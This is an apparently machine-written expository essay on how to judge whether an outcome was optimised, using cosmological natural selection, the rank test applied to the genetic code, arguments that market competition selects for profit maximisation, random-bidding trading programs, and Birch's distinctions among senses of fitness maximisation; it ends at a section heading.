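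Smolin replied in *The status of cosmological natural selection* that Vilenkin's calculation applies present-day physics to timescales about 10⁶⁰ times the age of the universe. The formula also favours the smallest possible black holes, for which nobody has a reliable theory. This reply seems fair. *Extending cosmological natural selection* also calls the physics controversial, but still regards the argument as a serious potential problem. Smolin also objected that Vilenkin's argument was purely theoretical. This objection is weaker because Smolin's own claims about lighter quarks and heavier neutrons are calculations too, though they extrapolate far less from known physics.

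Smolin also compared the argument to one about DNA. Almost every DNA sequence in nature belongs to a creature that can reproduce. Yet if empty space lasts forever, random fluctuations will eventually make far more DNA than living things ever did, and almost none of it will work. Biologists would ignore those sequences and consider only DNA made in cells, so Smolin proposed considering only universes born from the black holes that stars make. The cases differ in an important way. A stray strand of DNA almost never has descendants, but the theory assumes that black holes do. Leaving out the ones that Vilenkin counted changes the objective from the number of black holes to the number made by stars, and this needs a reason of its own. (Smolin noted that most of Vilenkin's black holes would vanish almost at once, which could be such a reason if black holes so short-lived leave no universe behind.)

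### When the prediction fails

Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin criticised moves like this in *The Spandrels of San Marco and the Panglossian Paradigm* (1979). They argued that when one explanation of a trait as an adaptation fails, biologists look for another. For example, biologists first explained horns and antlers as weapons against predators, and later as signals in contests between males. Gould and Lewontin allowed that the new explanations might be right, but objected that biologists seldom considered whether the trait was an adaptation at all.

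Trying more objectives weakens the evidence from a match. Suppose that a wrong objective has a 20% chance of matching the data by luck, and that the right one always matches. A match on the first attempt favours the objective by 5 to 1. But a researcher willing to try five independent objectives will find at least one match by luck 67% of the time, which reduces the likelihood ratio to about 1.5.

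Geoff Parker and John Maynard Smith answered this kind of criticism in *Optimality Theory in Evolutionary Biology* (1990). They held that biologists use these models to understand particular adaptations and the constraints on them, not to demonstrate that natural selection produces optimal solutions. They treated maximisation as a working assumption, and took a failed prediction to show that the biologist had misunderstood the costs, the benefits or the options. Parker's model of dung flies predicted that males should mate for 41 minutes, but they took about 36. The gap gave him a reason to look for something the model had left out.

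This is a good defence of the research, but it leaves open whether the flies maximise anything. A biologist who assumes maximisation and revises the rest of the model until it fits can't count that fit as evidence for maximisation. To provide evidence, the revised model has to predict something new that could turn out to be false. The revision that Pettifor and his colleagues tested made such a prediction, which would have been false if the great tits had done better with an extra chick.

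Smolin set himself a similar standard. He pointed out in 1997 that if a heavy neutron star were found, someone could save his theory by supposing that the strange quark's mass can't change without disrupting star formation. He thought this would be justified only if an independently supported theory required it. Bramante and Raj's revision does at least make new predictions. They suggest that most black holes will form over the next hundred trillion years, as dark matter makes the burnt-out remains of small stars collapse. This works only if dark-matter particles have certain masses and interact with ordinary matter at certain rates, and physicists can look for such particles with underground detectors.

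### Higher peaks and other explanations

A system that does better than every nearby alternative may still do worse than a distant one. When asked whether much stronger gravity would produce more black holes, Smolin (2014) answered in *Black holes in cosmological natural selection* that his theory predicts only a local maximum. Universes with very different constants could make far more black holes without contradicting it. Dekel and Alon found the best amount of one set of proteins, but a quite different set might let the bacteria grow faster. An observer can learn about such options only by comparing the system with alternatives that are far from it.

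A maximum also doesn't show how the system reached it, since nothing selected the ball in the valley for being low. Vaas says of Smolin's theory, in *Is there a Darwinian Evolution of the Cosmos?*, that even if the number of black holes were at a maximum, there might be another explanation for it, or none. Dekel and Alon could tell how their bacteria reached the maximum because they watched the populations evolve. The experiment on great tits leaves it more open how the birds reached theirs. A pair that laid its own best number of eggs may have judged how many young it could feed, or the female may have followed a simple rule, such as laying more eggs when she has more to eat.

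## Can comparison with random alternatives show that an outcome was optimised?

To compare an outcome with distant alternatives as well as nearby ones, an observer can draw alternatives at random from the whole feasible set and see how the actual outcome ranks among them. This *rank test* has three steps:

1. Fix an objective before looking at how well the system does on it.
2. Draw a large random sample of alternatives and calculate the value of each.
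3. Count the alternatives that do at least as well as the actual outcome, and divide by the size of the sample.

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky turned the resulting share into a score in *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008):

bits of optimisation = log₂(1 / share)

The score is 1 bit if half of the alternatives do at least as well, and about 20 bits if one in a million does.

A high score doesn't show what produced the outcome. A comment on *Measuring Optimization Power* describes a machine that has to print 10 million binary digits, all the same. Only two of the 2^10,000,000 possible strings succeed, so success scores 9,999,999 bits, yet a machine that can print only one of the two digits will always succeed. If no other path has as little action as the one the thrown ball takes, the ball's share is zero and its score is infinite. A process that made a million blind tries and kept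 the best would also score about 20 bits.

### The genetic code

Biologists have applied the rank test to the genetic code, the table by which cells translate genes into proteins. A cell reads a gene's message in three-letter words called *codons*, and the four letters (U, C, A and G) can form 64 of them. In the standard code, which nearly all organisms share, three codons mark the end of a protein and each of the other 61 stands for one of the 20 amino acids.

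Cells sometimes misread a letter of a codon. The codon UUU stands for phenylalanine, but a cell that misreads the middle letter will insert serine, tyrosine or cysteine instead. The error tends to do less harm if the inserted amino acid is chemically similar to the correct one, and in the standard genetic code similar amino acids often have similar codons. Freeland and Hurst (1998), in *The Genetic Code Is One in a Million*, tested whether the standard code limits this harm better than random codes do.

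They described each amino acid by its polar requirement, a measure related to how strongly it attracts water. For every possible misreading of a single letter, they squared the difference in polar requirement between the right amino acid and the wrong one. A code's error score is the average of these squares, and the objective is to make it as low as possible.

To generate each alternative code, they kept the standard code's three stop codons and its 20 groups of codons, and assigned the 20 amino acids to the groups at random. There are 20! possible codes of this kind, or about 2.4 × 10^18, and they sampled a million.

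With all misreadings weighted equally, 114 of the million codes had a lower error score than the standard code, which gives the standard code 13 bits. With more weight on the mistakes that cells seemed to make most often, such as misreading the third letter, only one code in the million did better. It scored 2.61, against 2.63 for the standard code and 7.63 for the average.

A single success in a million draws gives a rough estimate of the true share, with a 95% range of about 0.03 to 5.6 per million, or 25 to 17 bits. Freeland and Hurst also cautioned that they had limited data on how cells misread codons. But even the lowest figure, 13 bits without weights, is strong evidence that the amino acids were not assigned to codons at random.

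### How far is one in a million from the best?

If only one in a million of 2.4 × 10^18 codes is better than a given code, that still leaves 2.4 trillion better codes, and the best of them could be much better. Suppose the values of the codes followed a normal distribution (a bell curve). The one-in-a-million code would be 4.75 standard deviations above the mean, and the best code about 8.9. The one-in-a-million code would therefore have achieved only 54% of the possible improvement over an average code.

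The costs don't follow a bell curve. In Freeland and Hurst's sample, the standard code is only 3.7 standard deviations better than average. On a bell curve, about 108 codes in a million would beat it, but only one did. The cost is also an average of squares, so it can't fall below zero, which is only 5.7 standard deviations below the mean. No code could therefore be 8.9 standard deviations better than average. So the observer can't work out from the standard code's rank how much better the best code is.

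Novozhilov, Wolf and Koonin (2007), in *Evolution of the genetic code*, looked for better codes directly. They used the same weights, but drew their random codes so that each amino acid kept its usual number of codons. About four in a million of these codes beat the standard code. They then started from the standard code and repeatedly swapped amino acids between blocks of codons, each time making the swap that lowered the cost most, until no swap helped. After nine swaps, the cost had fallen from 2.65 to about 2.23.

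So the standard code isn't even at a local maximum of robustness, at least under swaps of this kind. When Novozhilov and his colleagues improved 300 random codes in the same way, 81% of them ended up better than the standard code, and about half ended up better than the improved standard code.

Although nobody has found the optimum, these figures put limits on how close the standard code comes to it. The average random code has a score of 6.87, and the standard code's score is 4.22 lower. Scores cannot fall below zero, so the reduction can be at most 6.87, and the standard code achieves at least 61% of the possible reduction. The improved version achieves a reduction of about 4.64, so the standard code achieves at most 91% of what is possible.

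Novozhilov and colleagues describe the standard code as about halfway up its local peak because it needs nine swaps to get there, while a random code needs 19 on average to reach its own peak. Measured by cost, the standard code is 91% of the way from an average code to its peak. Both descriptions are correct because later swaps reduce the cost by less.

They suggest that evolution stopped early because a swap changes every protein in the organism at once, which does more damage as organisms become more complex. David Ardell, who reviewed the paper, objected that this would make such swaps almost impossible once cells could reliably use all 20 amino acids. The authors accepted that their model of evolution was deliberately unrealistic. Better codes exist, but if Ardell is right, evolution may never have been able to reach them.

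### Testing for partial optimisation

The rank test measures how often chance would produce an outcome at least this good, but an observer should also consider how likely an optimiser would be to do no better. Another comment on *Measuring Optimization Power* gives the example of an outcome that scores 10 bits when any optimiser would have scored at least 100. Chance would do this well only once in 1,024 tries, but the outcome is still evidence against an optimiser.

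Młynarski, Hledík and colleagues dealt with this problem in *Statistical analysis and optimality of neural systems* (2021). Let θ be the settings of a system, such as the strengths of a neuron's connections, and let U(θ) be how well those settings perform. They suppose that the probability of each setting is proportional to

exp(βU(θ))

If β is zero, all settings are equally probable, regardless of performance. As β increases, the probability concentrates on the best settings. The observer then asks whether the data favour a β above zero, and how strongly.

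For example, suppose that a neuron has five possible settings, with performances from 0 to 4. The formula gives these probabilities:

| Performance | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| β = 0 | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| β = 1 | 1% | 3% | 9% | 23% | 64% |
| β = 5 | about 0% | about 0% | 0.005% | 0.7% | 99.3% |

Suppose an observer measures ten independent neurons and finds five with a performance of 4, three with 3 and two with 2. These data are 97 times more probable if β is 1 than if it is 0. But they are about 170 million times less probable if β is 5 than if it is 0, because a nearly perfect optimiser would rarely produce the two neurons with a performance of 2. The observer can conclude that something favours good settings, but not strongly enough to make every neuron optimal.

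The same method shows that a rank of one in a million is weaker evidence than it sounds. If the values follow a bell curve, multiplying by exp(βU) moves the curve upwards without changing its width. A single outcome with that rank is 4.75 standard deviations above the mean, and the β that best fits it centres the curve on it. This β gives the largest possible likelihood ratio over β = 0, which is exp(4.75² / 2), or about 79,000 to 1.

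In the example, the observer knew how every setting would perform, and so knew the optimum. If there are too many settings to list, the observer can estimate the probabilities from a random sample, but only when β is small, because a large β puts most of the probability on excellent settings that the sample will probably miss.

*Optimization and variability can coexist* (2025) argues that settings can vary widely even when they have been optimised, using examples from several biological systems in which performance close to the physical limit doesn't require finely tuned settings. The β method allows for this, because it gives two very different settings the same probability if they perform equally well. *Optimization in Visual Motion Estimation* notes that researchers can also assume, rather than test, that good settings are more probable, and use this assumption to help interpret their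 data.

### Which alternatives should count?

Both methods compare the outcome with a *reference class*, the set of alternatives from which the observer draws. Freeland and Hurst included only codes that group codons as the standard code does. In *Rare-event sampling analysis uncovers the fitness landscape of the genetic code*, Omachi, Saito and Furusawa (2023) dropped this restriction and let almost any codon stand for any amino acid, which allows about 10^79 codes. None of their ten billion random draws beat the standard code. They then used a method that searches for codes that perform well and corrects for the bias this introduces, and estimated that one code in 10^20 is better.

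| Study | Cost of an error | Alternatives | Share that do better | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeland and Hurst | Polar requirement, no weights | Same groups of codons | 114 in a million | 13 |
| Freeland and Hurst | Polar requirement, weighted | Same groups of codons | 1 in a million | 20 |
| Novozhilov and colleagues | Polar requirement, weighted | Each amino acid also keeps its number of codons | 4 in a million | 18 |
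| Omachi and colleagues | Polar requirement, weighted | Almost any code | 1 in 10^20 | 66 |

The standard code is the same in every row, and the last three rows use essentially the same cost function. Most of the increase from 20 to 66 bits therefore comes from the new reference class. Even so, about 10^59 codes in the larger class are better than the standard code.

Whether the extra 46 bits are evidence of selection depends on why the groups exist. Novozhilov and colleagues argue that they exist because the cell's machinery reads the third letter of a codon less strictly than the other two. If so, codes without such groups were unlikely to arise, and outperforming them is little evidence of selection. Omachi and colleagues reply that a few organisms use variant codes that break up the groups. This shows that other groupings are possible, but the variants differ from the standard code in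 only one or a few codons, so they give no reason to treat all 10^79 codes as equally likely.

An observer can raise the score as high as they like by adding bad alternatives. Adding 999 hopeless options for every serious one cuts the share of alternatives that do at least as well a thousandfold and raises the score by about 10 bits, without changing the outcome. Excluding alternatives can also affect the result. Omachi and colleagues required every code to include all 20 amino acids, since otherwise low-cost codes could leave some out. They also required at least two codons each for aspartic acid and glutamic acid, a rule they describe as artificial. Without it, about 99% of the low-cost codes they sampled had only one codon for each.

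A test for selection should compare the outcome with what would have happened without selection, weighting each alternative by its probability. Treating the alternatives as equally likely is convenient, but real processes can strongly favour some over others. When Omachi and colleagues simulated evolution, up to 30% of the runs that matched the standard genetic code's robustness ended in one type of code, which makes up only about 3% of all codes that robust. A process without selection could be just as uneven. If it often produced robust codes, even a rank of one in 10^20 among equally weighted codes would be weak evidence of selection.

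### What if the observer chose the objective afterwards?

If an objective rewards only the standard code, that code ranks first among the 2.4 × 10^18 codes that share its groups, which gives it a score of 61 bits. But each code has its own objective of this kind, so picking the right one also takes 61 bits, which leaves no evidence of optimisation. Yudkowsky similarly held that an observer who has to infer a target from the evidence uses up some of that evidence.

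Choosing an objective from a short list weakens the evidence much less. Freeland and Hurst used polar requirement because an earlier study of four chemical properties had found it gave the strongest result. Picking the best of four objectives can make the share of random alternatives that do as well look up to four times too small. Correcting for this would remove at most 2 bits of evidence, leaving about 18.

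A choice is harder to correct for when nobody knows how many options the researcher considered. Seo, Tlusty and Jo (2026), in *The genetic code at the balance point of error and demand*, tested all 1,159 codes that differ from the standard code in one codon. They varied the weight on the most common kind of error, in which a cell mistakes U for C or A for G (or the reverse) in a codon's third letter. If errors are scored by the square of the difference in polar requirement, the standard code is a local optimum only when this weight is above about 214. If they are scored by the plain difference, the weight only has to exceed 4.2, and the researchers consider values between about 5 and 8 realistic.

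Seo and colleagues take this as a reason to prefer the plain difference. They may be right to prefer it, but a fit obtained in this way is no evidence that evolution optimised the code. Their check on other chemical properties is better evidence. Under the standard code, errors still cause unusually small changes in an amino acid's volume or its tendency to avoid water, though the result is weaker for its electrical properties.

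An objective can also depend on the outcome less obviously. Biologists often judge how similar two amino acids are by how often one has replaced the other in related proteins. But the standard code makes some replacements easier than others, so a table of observed replacements partly reflects the code. Novozhilov and colleagues found that the standard code did better with such tables than with purely chemical measures, and for this reason decided not to use the tables. Seo and colleagues face a similar difficulty when they score how well the number of codons for each amino acid matches the amount that organisms use. They reduce it by using measured protein amounts for 13 of their 28 species, but acknowledge that they can't remove it, because every protein is made through the code.

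Researchers can derive the outcome from the objective instead of fitting an objective to the outcome. For example, *Deriving a genetic regulatory network from an optimization principle* (2023) calculates which settings of a gene network would transmit the most information, rather than adjusting the settings to match the data.

### By-products

A high rank may also be a by-product of selection for something else. Suppose selection has pushed a code 4.75 standard deviations above the mean on one objective. If a second objective has a correlation of 0.8 with the first, and both follow bell curves, the code should be about 3.8 standard deviations above the mean on the second too. Only about one random code in 14,000 would do better, which is nearly 14 bits of apparent optimisation, even though selection never favoured the second objective.

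The standard genetic code limits the damage both when a cell misreads a correct message and when a mutation changes the gene itself. Freeland and Hurst inferred that selection against misreading may have given protection against mutation as a side effect. The one random code that did better than the standard code against misreading did about as well as the standard code against mutation. But the best code they examined against mutation was much worse against misreading, where 872 codes in a million beat it. This comparison rests on only two alternative codes, so it justifies little more than further study.

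The side effect can be small when the objectives are only weakly related. *Robust genetic codes enhance protein evolvability* tested hundreds of thousands of alternative codes on data for six proteins to see how easily the proteins could evolve to work better. Codes that were more robust to errors tended to make this easier, but the correlation was fairly weak. The standard code is probably not one in a million by this measure.

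The cause might also have been the way the genetic code expanded, rather than selection for any kind of robustness. On one theory, cells first used only a few amino acids. As they evolved ways to make new amino acids from old ones, the new ones took over some of the old ones' codons. A new amino acid tends to be chemically similar to the one it is made from, so similar amino acids would have ended up with similar codons even if errors had never mattered.

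This theory makes a prediction that an observer can check. Amino acids that a cell makes by the same chemical route tend to share the first letter of their codons. Misreading the second or third letter leaves the first unchanged, so these are the errors that should do unusually little harm. Freeland and Hurst ranked the standard code separately for each letter, counting all misreadings equally:

| Misread letter | Share of random codes that do better |
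|---|---|
| First | 0.3% |
| Second | 22% |
| Third | 0.009% |

Only the result for the third letter fits the theory. The code limits the harm from misreading the first letter very well, though the theory gives no reason to expect this. It is unremarkable for the second letter, where the theory predicts it should do well. Selection against misreading explains the pattern better, because the data Freeland and Hurst used suggest that cells misread the second letter least often. Novozhilov and colleagues also report that this history alone doesn't account for how robust the code is. Selection could still have improved a code that began with similar amino acids close together. Then only part of the code's high rank would be due to selection.

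## Can competition make firms maximise profits that nobody calculates?

Selection for accuracy may have shaped the genetic code even though no cell compares one code with another. Some economists have argued that competition does something similar to firms. If they are right, a shop owner who has never worked out the most profitable price may still charge roughly that price, because shops that charged much more or less have gone out of business.

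The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Firms behave differently from one another, whether out of habit, guesswork or careful calculation.
2. Profits decide which firms survive and grow.
3. The surviving firms, taken together, therefore behave as if they maximised profit.

The conclusion doesn't follow from these premises alone. Suppose three bakeries could each earn $11 a day, but actually earn $5, $3 and −$1. The one that loses money closes, and the other two stay open although each earns less than half of what it could.

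### How well does a firm have to do?

Alchian drew a weaker conclusion, which is consistent with this example. He held that a firm needs positive profits to survive, not maximum profits, and that it earns them by doing better than its actual rivals. His conclusion also avoids the problem that, under uncertainty, nobody can say beforehand which action will maximise profit.

Friedman made a stronger claim in his 1953 essay. He argued that a firm prospers when it happens to act as an informed maximiser would, and tends to lose resources when it doesn't, even if habit or chance guides its decisions. He concluded that economists can accept the assumption of maximisation largely because it sums up what a firm must do to survive. Rosolino Candela, writing for Econlib, complains that economists have since interpreted Alchian in light of Friedman's essay and credited Alchian with a claim about maximisation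 that he rejected.

Strong competition brings the two versions closer together. *Market Competition and Selection* (Blume and Easley, 2007) quotes the economist Stephen Enke, who argued in 1951 that where firms compete actively, only those that come close to the best possible position will earn enough to survive. Suppose three bakers can make a loaf for $2, $3 and $4. At a price of $5, all three survive. If the cheapest baker keeps expanding until the price falls to $2.50, only that baker is left. That baker's method is the best in use, but it may be far from the best possible one, as with the farms that scored 100% against their peers.

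### The travellers from Chicago

Even the modest version lets an economist predict a good deal. Alchian imagined thousands of travellers setting out from Chicago, each choosing a road at random. Only one road has petrol stations. An economist who knows which one can predict that all the traffic will soon be on that road, because everyone else will have run out of petrol. The remaining travellers were lucky, though an observer might call them wise or far-sighted. If someone moves the petrol to another road, travellers stranded there can start moving again, so the pattern of traffic changes even though nobody has changed route.

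Alchian applied this reasoning to wages. Suppose that every business owner, when asked, says that a rise in wages wouldn't change how many people the firm employs. Employment per firm may still fall, as the following invented example shows. Two kinds of laundry each take in $1,500 a day:

| | Workers | Daily cost of machines | Profit at a wage of $100 | Profit at a wage of $140 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
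| Hand laundry | 10 | $200 | $300 | −$100 |
| Machine laundry | 5 | $700 | $300 | $100 |

When the wage rises, the hand laundries lose money and close. The average number of workers per laundry falls to 5, although every owner told the truth. Alchian concluded that economists can't test their theory of wages and employment by asking owners how they make decisions.

The economist can predict this change without knowing the best possible laundry. A laundry with 6 workers and $400 of machines would make $260 in profit at the higher wage, but if nobody has opened one, the machine laundries survive. So a fall in employment after a rise in wages is evidence that costs affect which firms survive, or that owners respond to costs, but not that the surviving firms earn as much as they could.

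### Surviving by luck

A firm that has lasted for a century may only have been lucky. Alchian illustrated this with an example from the French mathematician Émile Borel. Two million Parisians form a million pairs, and each pair tosses a coin once a second for eight hours a day. Whoever wins the first toss takes the lead, and the pair stops playing as soon as the scores are level again. Alchian wrote that about a hundred pairs would still be playing after ten years. If the players left the game to their heirs, a dozen or so pairs would still be playing after a thousand years.

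We can check these figures. The probability that a pair has not drawn level within n tosses is approximately

√(2/(πn))

For four tosses this gives 0.40, and the exact answer is 0.375. The approximation improves as n grows. Ten years of play with no days off comes to about 105 million tosses, so the probability is about 0.000078, and about 78 of the million pairs are left. After a thousand years, about 8 are left. Alchian's figures are a little high but roughly right.

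In each of the 78 pairs, the same player has been ahead for ten years, although the coin is fair. The longer a pair has lasted, the more likely it is to last another ten years. The chance is 71% for a pair that has lasted 10 years and 95% for one that has lasted 100, because by then the leader is usually far ahead. So if old firms fail less often than young ones, they may be better run, or they may have built up reserves through early luck.

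Alchian therefore held that nobody can infer anything from a firm's age without knowing how many firms started. Luck could explain 78 pairs remaining out of a million, but not out of a thousand, because luck would then leave any pairs at all only about 7% of the time. He added that the observer must know how large, risky and frequent each firm's commitments were. A firm that makes one large, risky commitment every ten years has had far fewer chances to fail than Borel's players.

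### What selection needs

Competition can't favour one way of running a firm unless firms stick to it, just as the travellers who chose the right road would have gained nothing if they had chosen again at random at every junction. The economist Edith Penrose objected in 1952 that firms have no equivalent of genes to fix their behaviour and pass it on. Sidney Winter developed the point in 1964, arguing that selection could favour profitable behaviour only if firms had fairly stable habits or routines.

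Alchian had already suggested imitation as the counterpart of heredity. Firms copy the mark-ups, accounting ratios and advertising policies of successful firms, and a firm that copies badly may find something better by accident. This is a reasonable answer, but imitation can also spread habits that had nothing to do with success, such as the way the surviving players in Borel's game hold the coin.

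Penrose also thought Alchian couldn't leave out motives. Animals compete because they produce more young than their surroundings can feed, but new firms enter a market because somebody hopes to make money there. Without that hope, there might be little competition to remove bad firms. She also saw no reason why an economist could work out which firms will survive but the people running them couldn't. Alchian could accept much of this, since he meant the random travellers as an extreme case and expected real owners to show some foresight. But the more the argument relies on owners seeking and planning for profit, the less it shows that firms can maximise profit without anyone representing it.

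For competition to select the most profitable behaviour, some firm must also have tried it. Alchian suggested that random variation among firms might be enough, just as someone will pick the winners of eight horse races if enough people bet at random. With ten horses in each race, a random bettor has a one in 100 million chance of doing so. A bakery has to make far more than eight decisions, and no economy has anywhere near 100 million bakeries to try the possible combinations. Defenders can reply, correctly, that owners don't search blindly, but this reply again relies on the calculation that the argument was supposed to do without.

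Selection also takes time. Suppose that one kind of firm earns 10% a year, another earns 5%, and both reinvest everything. If the more profitable kind starts with 1% of the industry's capital, it will have about 9% after 50 years and half after roughly a century. Tastes, technology and wages are unlikely to stay the same for that long. Selection works faster when profits differ more. A firm that loses a fifth of its capital every year will fail long before conditions change much, so selection is much better at removing disastrous behaviour than at separating good behaviour from the best.

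Even a long period of selection tests a firm only under the conditions that occurred. A shop that always adds 50% to its costs may have charged the most profitable price for decades, and may keep the same mark-up after a new tax makes a different one more profitable. Economists often want to assume maximisation so that they can predict what firms will do after such a change.

### Profits that don't lead to growth

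Success makes a firm grow only if the firm reinvests its earnings. In *Optimality and Natural Selection in Markets*, Blume and Easley (2002) model firms that can expand only from their own earnings. They prove that a firm with a consistently higher return will drive out one with a lower return if the owners are equally patient. In an earlier model by Winter and Richard Nelson, prices are fixed and every firm has access to the same technology, so one kind of firm is always the most profitable and eventually takes over. Friedman's argument works well under these conditions.

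A more profitable firm can lose to a less profitable one if its owner is less patient. Suppose one firm turns each dollar into $1.20, and its owner reinvests 80% of that, or 96 cents. Another turns each dollar into $1.10, but its owner reinvests 90%, or 99 cents. The less profitable firm gains about 3% on its rival in each period and eventually dominates the market.

Bad luck can also remove firms that maximise profit. The 2007 survey by Blume and Easley describes a result by Prajit Dutta and Roy Radner, who defined a maximising firm as one that pays its owners the highest expected dividends, with later payments discounted. Such a firm keeps only a limited reserve and pays out the rest, so a long enough run of losses will bankrupt it. Suppose, for illustration, that a firm has a one-in-five chance of losing $1 million each year, and that any other year fully restores its reserve. It will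 last 155 years on average with a reserve of $3 million, and about 19,500 years with $6 million. Owners may well prefer to take the extra $3 million as dividends, but the firms that survive longest will mostly be those whose owners left it in.

### When success changes prices

The rule that is most profitable when few firms use it may not be when many do. In one of Blume and Easley's 2002 examples, two firms buy the same input and use it to make two goods, x and y, for sale in the next period. Firm 1 makes mostly x and firm 2 mostly y. People like to use the two goods together, so when there is too much x, its price collapses.

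If firm 1 has too much money, it makes too much x and takes a loss. It then has too little money, makes too little x, and earns a large profit because the price rises sharply. These swings die away if people readily buy more of whichever good is cheaper. They continue forever if a 1% change in relative prices changes the proportions in which people buy the goods by less than about 0.4%. If the figure is 0.25%, for example, firm 1 would have about 53% of the money available for buying inputs in the efficient outcome. But if it starts with 60%, the formulas in the example give it 40%, 81%, 33% and 91% in the next four periods.

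Both firms in this example maximise their profit in every period, given the money they have. Competition therefore has no non-maximising firms to remove, yet the market never settles on the mix of goods that would suit people best. So even if selection leaves only maximisers, an economist can't assume that the whole market behaves like the textbook market of maximisers.

Efficient firms can even disappear. The table below shows the four firms in another of Blume and Easley's examples. The returns are based on invented prices. The input costs $1 a unit, and in each period one good sells for $4 and the other for $0.20.

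| Firm | Output from one unit of input | Return on $1 when y is expensive | Return on $1 when x is expensive | Return over both periods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 of x, 0.1 of y | $0.60 | $4.02 | $2.41 |
| 2 | 0.05 of x, 1 of y | $4.01 | $0.40 | $1.60 |
| 3 | 0.9 of x, 0.15 of y | $0.78 | $3.63 | $2.83 |
| 4 | 0.3 of x, 0.7 of y | $2.86 | $1.34 | $3.83 |

Firms 3 and 4 are wasteful. If firm 1 used nine-tenths of a unit of input and firm 2 used the other tenth, they would make 0.905 of x and 0.19 of y, which is more of both goods than firm 3 makes from a whole unit. A different split of the input between firms 1 and 2 beats firm 4. But the wasteful firms make a more balanced mix of goods, so they lose less when a price collapses. In Blume and Easley's simulations, only firms 3 and 4 survive if people are reluctant enough to substitute one good for the other. An entrepreneur who then discovers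 firm 1's method will go bankrupt, even if they start with a third of all the money.

Defenders have a good reply to this example. If firms 1 and 2 merged, the new firm would drive out the other two, as Blume and Easley acknowledge. Investors who foresaw the swings would also end them by moving their money each time to the firm about to profit. But when Blume and Easley add investors who all forecast correctly, firms that don't maximise profit never receive any money. The profit-maximising outcome then comes from the investors' forecasts rather than from selection among firms.

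Investors who forecast badly may keep funding unprofitable firms, and in some of the examples their own wealth grows. Whether competition removes such investors depends on what they can trade. According to the 2007 survey, if investors are equally patient, some have correct beliefs, and all can trade claims on every possible future event, only those with correct beliefs keep their wealth in the long run. Real markets don't offer claims on every possible event.

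Blume and Easley chose the numbers in these examples to make the survival argument fail, so the examples show that it can fail but not how often it does. Friedman also relied less on survival than on the many occasions when economists had assumed maximisation and made predictions that nobody had contradicted, though he admitted that this record was hard to document. Tjalling Koopmans suggested, and Blume and Easley agree, that if selection is the reason for believing that firms maximise profit, economists should put selection itself into their models, because it leads to maximisation only under certain conditions.

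### Programs that bid at random

An observer of real firms usually doesn't know the highest profit they could have made. In an experiment published in 1993, Dhananjay Gode and Shyam Sunder set what each unit was worth to every buyer and what it cost every seller, so they could calculate the largest total gain that trading could produce.

They used a *continuous double auction*, in which buyers can post bids and sellers asking prices at any time, and a trade happens whenever a bid meets an asking price. A trade produces a gain equal to the buyer's value minus the seller's cost, and the price only determines how the two share it. Suppose that three buyers value a unit at $10, $8 and $4, and three sellers have costs of $3, $5 and $9. The total gain is largest, at $10, when the two buyers with the highest values trade with the two sellers with the lowest costs. If the $4 buyer also buys from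 the $9 seller, the total falls to $5, so the market is only 50% efficient.

Gode and Sunder compared human traders with two kinds of computer program that chose their bids and asking prices at random. *Don't Let Your Robots Grow Up To Be Traders* explains that the programs did not learn, because the range they drew from never changed. One kind could bid or ask any amount. In the other kind, buyers never bid more than a unit was worth to them and sellers never asked for less than it cost them, a rule Gode and Sunder called a budget constraint.

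In the five markets, the constrained programs achieved between 97% and nearly 100% of the largest possible gain. Human traders achieved between 90% and 100%, and the unconstrained programs between about 49% and 90%. Gode and Sunder concluded that traders achieved so much of the possible gain largely because of the auction's structure, regardless of their motives or intelligence.

Random bidding can work because the programs can't trade at a loss. The $4 buyer can't bid more than $4, so the $8 and $10 buyers will usually outbid them, and the $9 seller can't ask for less than $9, so they seldom find a buyer. The programs don't improve and none goes out of business, so the auction selects trades rather than traders. As with Gary Becker's random shoppers, a limit on what each individual can do produces orderly results for the group. In later simulations, the high efficiency also depended heavily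 on the rule that each trade cancelled every other offer, which made the programs draw new ones.

Gjerstad and Shachat (2021), in *Individual Rationality and Market Efficiency*, argue that the budget constraint actually imposes *individual rationality*, because it prevents each program from making any trade that would leave it worse off. The organisers of a real auction may stop buyers from bidding more money than they have, but they have no reason to stop a buyer with $20 from bidding $12 for a unit that is worth only $10 to that buyer. To prevent such bids with a budget limit, they would have to find out what the unit was worth to each buyer and confiscate any money above that amount. Since the programs without the constraint did much worse, Gjerstad and Shachat conclude that the traders' behaviour matters as well as the rules of the auction.

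They also reject the claim that prices converge. In a typical trading period, the standard deviation of prices was 8.53 with the constrained random programs, 1.70 with people, and 1.74 with a program that learned from earlier bids and trades. Cliff and Bruten add in *Zero is Not Enough* that even the average price can be far from its theoretical level when supply and demand are not symmetrical. The random programs therefore matched people on total gain but not on prices, a difference that measuring efficiency alone would have missed.

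The objection seems right about the constraint, but the result is still surprising. A trader that only refuses losses falls far short of maximising its own profit, since it may sell for $5 when it could have got $9. *Is individual rationality essential to market price formation?* also describes the programs as improving their position without maximising. Each constrained program does need a state that represents its own value or cost, which it uses to limit its bids, but no program represents the total gain. Neither does a human trader who cares only about their own profit. The market still comes within a few per cent of the maximum total gain, which Gode and Sunder could tell only because they had set all the values and costs themselves.

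## Does natural selection maximise anything?

Textbooks on animal behaviour commonly assume that natural selection maximises fitness (here, an animal's number of surviving offspring) within the limits of what is feasible. This resembles the claim that competition leaves only profit-maximising firms. Most population geneticists, who study how the frequencies of genes change over generations, doubt that anyone can justify the assumption. Genes provide the stable inheritance that Penrose found missing among firms, but the way organisms inherit them creates other problems for the assumption.

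### Four meanings of maximisation

In *Natural selection and the maximization of fitness*, the philosopher Jonathan Birch distinguishes four claims that people make when they say selection maximises fitness. He labels them MAX-A to MAX-D.

| | Where a population settles | Which way selection moves it |
|---|---|---|
| Average fitness of the population | It settles where, and only where, average fitness is at a maximum (MAX-A) | Towards higher average fitness (MAX-B) |
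| Fitness of each individual | It settles where, and only where, every individual has the best feasible trait (MAX-C) | Towards the state in which every individual has the best feasible trait (MAX-D) |

The top row matches the geneticist Sewall Wright's 1932 picture of a population climbing a landscape whose height is average fitness. The bottom row is closer to economics because it treats each organism as if it chose the best of its options.

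None of these claims implies another, as Birch argues in *Fitness maximization*. For example, selection might always move a population towards higher fitness, yet the population might stop before it reaches even a local maximum. Two examples with invented numbers show how one claim in the table can be true when another is false.

### A peak where most individuals fall short

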